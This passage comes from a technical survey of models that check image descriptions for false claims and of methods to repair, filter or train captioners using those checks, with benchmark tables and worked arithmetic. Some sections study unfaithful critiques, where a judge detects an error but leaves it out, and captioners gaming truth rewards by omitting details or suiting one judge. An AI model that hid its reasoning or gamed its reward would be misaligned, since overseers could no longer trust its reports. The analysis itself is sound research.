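| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.2 | 32.0 | 63% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 50.9 | 28.2 | 55% |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.1 | 11.0 | 35% |
| Trained annotator | 90.6 | 71.4 | 79% |

GPT-4o's 70% is close to the share of its critiques that raters accepted on DOCCI-Critique. The annotator reached only 79%, even with the correct answers to the questions, so strict scoring probably accounts for part of each model's shortfall. InternVL2-8B correctly explained about a third of the errors it found, so a correct verdict from a small model is poor evidence that its critique will be right.

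In the second part of the test, models received an answer with a critique and tried to answer again. Wu and colleagues scored them by subtracting the share of right answers that became wrong from the share of wrong answers that became right. GPT-4o scored 76.2 points with human critiques but 28.8 with its own. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 33.4 with human critiques and −10.2 with its own, so its own critiques made its answers worse overall.

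The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of human critiques. The annotators had the correct answers, and telling a model that its "yes" is wrong gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question. Telling it that a sentence in a description gets a color wrong reveals less, because many other colors are still possible.

Wu and colleagues found that models had more trouble criticizing visual claims than criticizing reasoning. The models also tended not to label inputs incorrect, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did so for just 5.7% of them. When models did find an error, they also rejected later steps that didn't depend on it. A checker that reads the preceding sentences could do the same, for example by rejecting a true statement about the flamingos' reflections because the count before it was wrong. Gordon and colleagues did not test VNLI-Critique for this.

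### Whether the critique is the reason for the verdict

A critique can be true without being the reason the checker rejected the sentence. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, a definition that *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) takes from earlier work on language. VNLI-Critique's critiques may not be faithful, because it writes them in response to a separate prompt. It could reject the sentence about the parked motorcycle because the sentence contradicts itself, and use the photograph only when asked for a critique. The critique would then describe the motorcycle's position correctly but give the wrong reason for the verdict.

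Models sometimes fail to use what they can see. According to *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge may answer a direct question about an image correctly and still accept a response that contradicts the image. Such a model could write a good critique of a sentence it just accepted. A model can also detect an error but leave it out of what it writes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that text-only models reached the right answer despite planted mistakes, which they never mentioned.

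One way to test the role of the image is to change it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, took texts with a false visual claim and edited each image to make the claim true. A judge that relies on the image should then change its verdict. Their score is

VGS = *P*(verdict changes after the edit) − *P*(verdict changes after a harmless re-encoding).

If 60% of verdicts change after the edit and 5% after the re-encoding, the score is 0.55. A judge that ignores the image scores 0. Across four datasets, the average scores of the nine judges tested ranged from −0.01 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

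A judge that uses the image can still score low if it fails to detect the edit. Llama 3.2 Vision scored 0 on one dataset of 22 examples, yet with the original images it rated the true text above the false text every time. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend reporting both measurements.

They tested verdicts, not critiques, but the method could be adapted. Suppose a checker rejects the sentence about the racing car because, according to its critique, the number 16 is on the front. A researcher could move the number to the side in the image and run the checker again. If it now accepts the sentence, the number's position probably influenced the verdict. If it still rejects the sentence, either something else caused the verdict or the checker missed the edit. Asking the checker where the number is in the new image would help distinguish these cases.

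Another approach is to have the model gather evidence before it decides. Wu and colleagues' LookBack method turns each step of an answer into questions and has the model answer them from the image before asking for the verdict and critique. It raised GPT-4o's overall score on VISCO, which combines F1 for answers, steps and explanations, from 52.2 to 57.7, and InternVL2-26B's from 25.2 to 38.7. *MJ1* (2026) reports smaller gains, of 1.7 and 3.8 points on two kinds of task, from having a judge verify claims against the images in a fixed sequence of steps. The verdict can depend on the written reasons only if they come first, but neither result proves that those reasons are faithful.

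Having a second model read the critiques is a less reliable safeguard. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges first rated wrong answers without any explanation. When they saw the same answers with a plausible explanation, they accepted 36–39% of those they had called definitely incorrect. A well-written but false critique could probably mislead a reviewing model in the same way, so it would be safer for that model to answer questions about the image before seeing the critique.

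## Using the checker to repair, filter and train

A program can use a checker's output to correct false sentences, keep them out of training data, or train a captioner to write fewer of them. Repair needs an accurate critique, while filtering needs only scores that rank true sentences above false ones. Training demands more of the checker because it steers the captioner towards any text the checker scores too highly, even if it is false.

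### Correcting an anime portrait

Gordon and colleagues call their repair procedure Critic-and-Revise. As in the motorcycle example, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites the sentences that VNLI-Critique rejects, following its critiques. In another example, VNLI-Critique rejected three of the eight sentences describing an anime-style portrait of a young man. The description came from PixelProse, a collection of 16.9 million descriptions written by an older Gemini model.

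| Original claim | Critique | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| He looks at the viewer, with one hand on his chin and the other holding his jacket. | His hands are not visible. | He looks at the viewer. |
| Some light comes from the left. | The light comes from the right. | Some light comes from the right. |
| There is a quotation at the top. | The text is at the bottom. | There is a quotation at the bottom. |

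The revisions to the light and the quotation replace one detail with another. The revision to the pose only deletes a claim, which is reasonable if the hands are out of sight. A test that counts true sentences scores both kinds of change the same, although a deletion leaves the reader with less information.

### How many sentences it repaired

Gordon and colleagues ran the procedure on descriptions from PixelProse and from DetailCaps-4870, which has three machine-written descriptions for each of 4,870 images. People judged the flagged sentences before and after revision. The table shows results per 100 flagged sentences. The number of repairs is calculated from the published percentages.

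| | DetailCaps-4870 | PixelProse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before revision | 15 | 24 |
| Not correct before revision | 85 | 76 |
| Correct after revision | 61 | 75 |
| Not correct after revision | 39 | 25 |
| False sentences repaired, at least | 46 of 85 (54%) | 51 of 76 (67%) |

The number of repairs is a minimum because revision may have spoiled some true sentences. On DetailCaps-4870, if all 15 true sentences stayed true, the other 46 correct sentences were repairs. If revision spoiled five of the 15, 51 were repairs. Either way, revision helped considerably, but 39% of the revised sentences were not correct.

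Gordon and colleagues call the 15% a false positive rate, which usually means the share of true sentences that a checker flags. Here the 15% is the share of flagged sentences that were true, so 85% of the flags were right. Calculating the usual rate would also require human judgements of the sentences that VNLI-Critique accepted, but the experiment covers only the flagged ones.

The effect on whole descriptions is therefore unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from earlier figures. On DOCCI-Critique, VNLI-Critique caught about three-quarters of false sentences and flagged about 7% of true ones. At those rates, in a text with 1,000 sentences, 200 of them false, it would flag 150 false sentences and 56 true ones. If revision repaired 54% to 67% of the flagged false sentences and spoiled none of the true ones, the share of false sentences would fall from 20% to between 10% and 12%. Deleting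 every flagged sentence would lower it to about 6%, but would also remove the 56 true sentences.

Revision is riskier with a more accurate captioner. The hypothetical checker described earlier, which catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of true sentences, would flag 104 false and 187 true sentences in 2,000 sentences written by GPT-5. Repairing 60% of the flagged false sentences would remove 62 errors. If revision also introduced errors into more than a third of the flagged true sentences, the text would end up with more errors than before. This is plausible because about a third of the needless repairs in the picture-editing study by Agarwal and colleagues spoiled the picture.

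### The checker's opinion of the repairs

VNLI-Critique also judged the revised sentences and accepted 64% of them on DetailCaps-4870 and 61% on PixelProse. Gordon and colleagues describe this as strong self-consistency, but it is weak evidence that the repairs were right. If VNLI-Critique gets the direction of the light wrong, its critique will include the error and the reviser will copy it. The same error could then lead VNLI-Critique to accept the new sentence.

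VNLI-Critique's verdicts also differ from the human ones. People judged 75% of the revised sentences correct on PixelProse and 61% on DetailCaps-4870, while VNLI-Critique accepted a slightly higher share on DetailCaps-4870 than on PixelProse. Out of every 100 revised PixelProse sentences, it must have rejected at least 14 that people considered correct. On DetailCaps-4870 the totals were similar, but people and the checker may still have disagreed about individual sentences.

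VNLI-Critique rejected more than a third of the revisions, even though they were based on its own critiques. Some original sentences may have had a second error that the critique left out, or the reviser may have followed the critique badly. A second round of checking and revision might fix some of these sentences but could also introduce new errors.

The experiment had no control in which Gemini revised the sentences without a critique, so it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed. Gemini could have made many sentences true just by removing details. It is also a vision-language model whose own critiques human raters judged fairly good, so it might have corrected many errors by looking at the image itself. A better test would compare revisions based on VNLI-Critique's critiques with revisions Gemini makes when given the image and told only that the sentence contains an error. Raters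 would also count the correct details that each version keeps.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that revised descriptions could make better training data, but they did not train a model on them. They also considered having one model produce the corrected sentence directly. They prefer two steps because the critique lets developers see what kinds of errors a captioner makes.

### Rewriting the whole description

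In *Enhancing Large Vision-Language Models with Ultra-Detailed Image Caption Generation*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured completeness as well as truth. Their system also has a critic and a rewriter, but the critic comments on every claim, and the rewriter uses all the comments to revise the full text all at once.

To train the critic, Zeng and colleagues first generated descriptions of 200,000 images. An existing scoring model picked out poor descriptions, and people corrected 70,000 of them. GPT-4o compared each original with its corrected version and summarized the errors. It then received the image, the summary and one claim at a time, and wrote a step-by-step assessment of the claim. This produced about 120,000 examples for training the critic, a version of Qwen2-VL-7B. The human corrections were important because, according to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o alone was unreliable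 at counting objects in crowded scenes, locating objects and dealing with partly hidden ones.

They also used the 70,000 corrections to train the captioner by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred version of a text and less likely to produce the rejected one. Inspectors then compared descriptions of 411 images with reference descriptions that people had revised. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that were at least as good as the reference in each respect.

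| Captioner | Completeness | Freedom from hallucination | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 64.4 | 63.5 | 92.5 |
| After DPO | 64.8 | 71.3 | 99.5 |
| After DPO, with critic and rewriter | 68.6 | 73.0 | 97.8 |

DPO reduced hallucination much more than the critic and rewriter did. Rewriting improved the hallucination score by only 1.7 points, or about seven descriptions, which could easily be chance. It raised completeness by about 16 descriptions and lowered text quality by about seven. On a separate benchmark, descriptions barely changed in average length, from 174 words to 172, so the small improvement in accuracy doesn't seem to come from deleting large amounts of text.

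This gain is much smaller than the 46 points in Critic-and-Revise, but the two experiments measured different things. Gordon and colleagues rated only sentences that the checker had flagged, most of which were false. Zeng and colleagues rated whole descriptions, which included text that needed no correction and came from a captioner that people's corrections had already improved.

Zeng and colleagues also trained other vision-language models on 1.5 million descriptions from their full process. One version of LLaVA-1.5 improved from 58.2 to 61.7 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, and from 85.9 to 87.3 on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present. The descriptions were also more detailed than ordinary training captions, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed to these gains.

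### Keeping only the highest-scoring sentences

A developer with plenty of descriptions can discard doubtful sentences instead of repairing them. Saito and colleagues tested this by having Llama-4 109B score the sentences in HalDec-Bench and keeping the top 20%. This reduced the share of false sentences in GPT-4o's text from 8.2% to 5.0%. The reduction was larger for weaker captioners such as ShareGPT.

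The filter works even though Llama-4's AUROC on GPT-4o's text is only about 68, because a model can be unreliable on doubtful sentences and still be right about most of those it scores highest. But the filter discards roughly ten true sentences for each false one it removes. Of the 12,790 labeled sentences in GPT-4o's text, about 1,050 are false. Keeping the highest-scoring fifth leaves about 2,560 sentences, of which 128 (5%) are false, so the filter discards about 9,300 true sentences to remove about 920 false ones. This is acceptable only if more text is easy to generate. Changing the captioner could achieve nearly as much, since 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences in the benchmark are false without any filtering.

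The filter probably also changes what the remaining text is about. Because checkers favor general opening sentences, "A bird is sitting on a fence post" is more likely to be kept than a sentence about which way the bird is looking. Checkers most often miss errors in directions and numbers, so these would make up a larger share of the errors that remain. A captioner trained on the filtered text might learn to write general statements and still get directions and numbers wrong.

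Developers could reduce the preference for opening sentences by keeping the highest-scoring fifth of sentences at each position. They could also count how many colors, numbers and spatial relations remain after filtering. Llama-4's scores for GPT-4o's text cluster near 0 and 100, so choosing between two high-scoring sentences may mean relying on a very small difference or breaking a tie.

Saito and colleagues also tested whether filtering helps train another model. Qwen2 wrote five million captions, and Qwen3-VL selected about one million with the highest scores. They trained CLIP on these and, for comparison, on a random selection of about the same size. The table shows how often the correct match was among CLIP's top five results when it searched for images by caption or for captions by image.

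| Training captions | COCO, finding images (%) | COCO, finding captions (%) | Flickr8k, finding images (%) | Flickr8k, finding captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.5 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 90.2 |
| Random selection | 56.3 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 93.6 |
| Highest-scoring captions | 58.6 | 77.1 | 84.1 | 93.0 |

Filtering beat random selection in three of the four tests, by 1.3 to 2.4 points, which is good evidence that it improved the data for this purpose. But COCO and Flickr8k use short captions about the main content of an image, so favoring general statements may have helped CLIP as much as removing errors did. A captioner that needs to describe small details might benefit less.

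### Choosing the best of 64 descriptions

A checker can also improve a captioner's output without training the captioner. In best-of-*n* selection, the captioner writes *n* descriptions of the same image and a program keeps the one with the highest score from the checker. Gunjal and colleagues tried this in 2023 with the checker they had trained on M-HalDetect. People then measured the percentage of accurate words in descriptions of 50 new images, excluding subjective analysis.

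| Captioner | Ordinary output (%) | Best of 16 (%) | Best of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 71 | 82 | 87 |
| LLaVA | 80.5 | 83.4 | – |
| mPLUG-Owl | 47.6 | 70.7 | – |

When the checker picked the best of 64 descriptions, InstructBLIP's share of inaccurate words fell from 29% to 13%, a reduction of 55%. When the worst was kept instead, 47% of the words were inaccurate. The checker could therefore distinguish good descriptions from bad ones, at least for this old captioner. It also helped LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, although its training data came only from InstructBLIP. Gunjal and colleagues report a 57% reduction for mPLUG-Owl, but their figures for accurate content imply 44%.

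Writing 64 descriptions instead of 16 takes four times as much computation, and it helped less than going from one to 16. An example shows why the benefit levels off. Suppose 20% of a captioner's descriptions are free of errors, and a checker passes 95% of these and 10% of the others. The checker then passes 27% of all descriptions, and 70% of those that pass are free of errors (0.19/0.27). With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%, and with 16 it is over 99%. Further attempts make it more likely that a description will pass, but the chance that the one chosen is free of errors stays at 70%. Raising that chance requires a better checker, or one whose scores also distinguish accurate descriptions from flawed ones among those that pass.

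### Training on the marked errors

Best-of-64 selection is too slow for most practical uses, so Gunjal and colleagues also trained InstructBLIP directly on the human labels. Their method, fine-grained DPO, uses the segments that annotators marked as accurate or inaccurate within a single description, whereas ordinary DPO needs pairs of texts, one preferred to the other.

For each segment *y*, let *x* be everything that comes before it, including the image. Training compares the probability that the new model gives the segment with the probability from the original model:

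*r* = log(π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_original(*y* | *x*)).

Training tries to reduce a loss, which is −log σ(β*r*) for an accurate segment and −log σ(−β*r*) for an inaccurate one, where σ is the sigmoid function and β is 0.5. At first the two models are identical, so *r* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the new model makes an inaccurate segment half as likely, the loss for that segment falls to about 0.53. Training therefore makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely.

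After this training, 83% of InstructBLIP's words were accurate, and the share of inaccurate words had fallen by 41%. Choosing the best of 16 descriptions gave a similar 82%, but the trained model has to write only one.

These results came from treating subjective analysis as neutral. When Gunjal and colleagues treated it as an error, accuracy was 70%, slightly lower than without training. They suggest this is because InstructBLIP usually ended its descriptions with a sentence of analysis. Discouraging that sentence made the model write more, perhaps after it had run out of accurate things to say.

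The successful version had a different drawback. Its descriptions became slightly more generic and possibly less precise. Gunjal and colleagues had pointed out that a model that outputs nothing doesn't hallucinate but isn't helpful either, so they measured errors as a share of the words. This removes the direct advantage of writing fewer words, but a captioner can still improve its score by leaving out everything it is unsure about.

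### Why a reward for truth favors saying less

Suppose a captioner could make five claims about a photograph, whose probabilities of being true are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. The table shows its expected score under three rewards if it starts with the most certain claim and errors are independent.

| Number of claims | Share of claims that are true | Chance that all are true | True claims minus 4 × false claims |
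|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 97% | 94% | 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 2.20 |
| 4 | 92% | 72% | 2.45 |
| 5 | 86% | 43% | 1.45 |

A reward for the share of true claims and a reward for error-free descriptions are both highest when the captioner makes only one claim. The reward in the last column adds one point for each true claim and subtracts four for each false one, so the captioner does best by making four claims and leaving out the most doubtful. In general, if each false claim subtracts λ points, adding a claim raises the expected reward when its probability of being true is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.8 here.

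Rewarding a captioner for each true claim creates a different problem, because it could add trivial ones, such as that the photograph has a left side and a right side. A good reward must also depend on whether the description covers what matters in the image. Two methods from 2026 do this in different ways, both using reinforcement learning. The captioner writes several descriptions of an image, a judge model scores them, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

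### A second reward for answering questions

Tang and colleagues add a reward for completeness in their method, CCCaption. Four vision-language models wrote questions about each of 44,000 training images, about ten per image. During training, a judge model tries to answer some of these questions from the description alone. The completeness reward is the share it answers correctly. For the correctness reward, another judge looks at the image and scores up to five statements from the description between 0 and 1. The total is

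*R* = 0.05 × completeness + 0.95 × correctness.

Tang and colleagues explain that hallucinations are sparse, so many descriptions of an image will have similar correctness scores. Completeness can decide between such descriptions despite its small weight. For example, answering two more questions out of five adds 0.02 to the total. But if the judge rates one of the five statements as certainly false, the total falls by 0.19, more than a perfect completeness score could make up for.

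They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both. In the table, coverage is the percentage of questions that a model could answer from the description, and truth is a score for how many of the description's statements a judge model accepted. OCRBench mainly tests reading text in images, and ChartQA uses charts.

| Reward | OCRBench, coverage | OCRBench, truth | ChartQA, coverage | ChartQA, truth |
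|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.2 | 82.3 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

On OCRBench, rewarding correctness alone raised the truth score by about one point and lowered coverage by almost ten. The captioner may have learned to leave out text it found hard to read. On ChartQA, coverage didn't fall, so rewarding correctness alone doesn't always reduce it. Using both rewards gave the best coverage on both datasets and kept some of the improvement in truth.

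Rewarding completeness alone can make descriptions less accurate. Tang and colleagues report that CapRL, an earlier method that rewards only answers to questions, lowered a model's truth score from 67.8 to 66.9. The questions don't cover everything in a description, so the model could add false details elsewhere without losing reward.

Across the nine datasets in each evaluation, CCCaption raised average coverage from 50.1 to 52.8, but average truth only from 70.2 to 70.6. Truth may have improved so little partly because the correctness judge was Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the captioner started from, so it probably missed many of the same details. Both scores come from models, so human ratings would be needed to confirm the improvement.

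### Counting omissions as errors

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests a different solution on a much larger captioner, based on Qwen3-VL-32B. In the comparison method, a judge, Gemini-3-Pro, gives the whole description a single score from 0 to 10. Training on this score quickly reduced hallucinations, but the descriptions became much shorter and left out more facts, evidently because the score penalized false claims more than omissions. The same happened, though less severely, when the judge also saw a reference description.

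In the new method, the judge compares the captioner's description with a reference description by Gemini-3-Pro and lists the differences. It then checks each difference against the image and decides which description is right, if either is. The reference can be wrong too, so the captioner doesn't lose points just for disagreeing with it. The judge can also record an error when the captioner leaves out an important detail that the reference includes, so the captioner can now lose points for skipping difficult details.

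Errors count for 1, 1.25 or 1.6 points depending on their severity. If *D* is the number of differences, *A* the captioner's error points and *B* the reference's, the two versions of the reward are

*R*_relative = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *B*) / (1.6 × *D*),

*R*_actor-only = 1 − *A* / (1.6 × *D*).

The fraction in the relative reward is limited to values from −1 to 1. Suppose there are five differences, and the captioner has one minor and one severe error, for 2.6 points, while the reference has one error worth 1.25. The relative reward is then about 0.42 and the actor-only reward about 0.68. If the captioner adds five correct details that the reference lacks, there are ten differences, and the actor-only reward rises to about 0.84. The method can reward a longer description if the additions are true.

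Two further rules close loopholes in the reward. If the judge finds no differences, the captioner gets a neutral reward instead of a perfect one, because a short, vague description might give the judge little to compare. The reward also falls if the description uses phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" too often. A few hedges are allowed without penalty, and the number depends on the length of the text.

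The table shows how the captioners scored on a separate public test of detailed description, both in average F1 and in giving the number of objects. All the reinforcement learning started from the same captioner.

| Training | Average | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting captioner | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Single score, without a reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Single score, with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
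| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 |

The relative reward improved the captioner, while both versions of the single score made it worse, especially at giving numbers. The trained captioner beat the reference model, Gemini-3-Pro, on the number of objects, 49.8 to 48.5, so the improvement isn't just imitation. Gemini-3-Pro still had the higher average, 75.7.

Even when omissions are counted, developers have to choose between fewer false claims and fewer missing facts. *ClaimDiff-RL* shows this by varying the weight of more severe errors in the relative reward, before applying the penalty for hedging. The figures are averages per description on 160 images with human-written reference descriptions.

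| Points for minor, medium and severe errors | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Going from equal weights to the strongest ones removed 0.86 false claims per description but left out 0.43 more facts. That tradeoff may suit someone who can't see the image and has to act on the description, but perhaps not someone searching an archive for small details.

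Gemini-3-Pro both provided the training reward and counted these errors, so the captioner may have learned to score well with this particular judge. Human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%. GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with Gemini-3-Pro about which descriptions had more errors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts. Missing facts are harder to judge because doing so requires deciding which details were important enough to mention.

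The judge also found fewer errors without a reference. For the same captioner, the average number of false claims it counted fell from 1.52 to 0.97, and the number of missing facts from 0.80 to 0.44. Some of the extra errors it counted with a reference may be false alarms that the reference prompted. But the reference probably also helped the judge notice details it would otherwise have overlooked. A checker that sees only the image and the description has to notice those details without that help.
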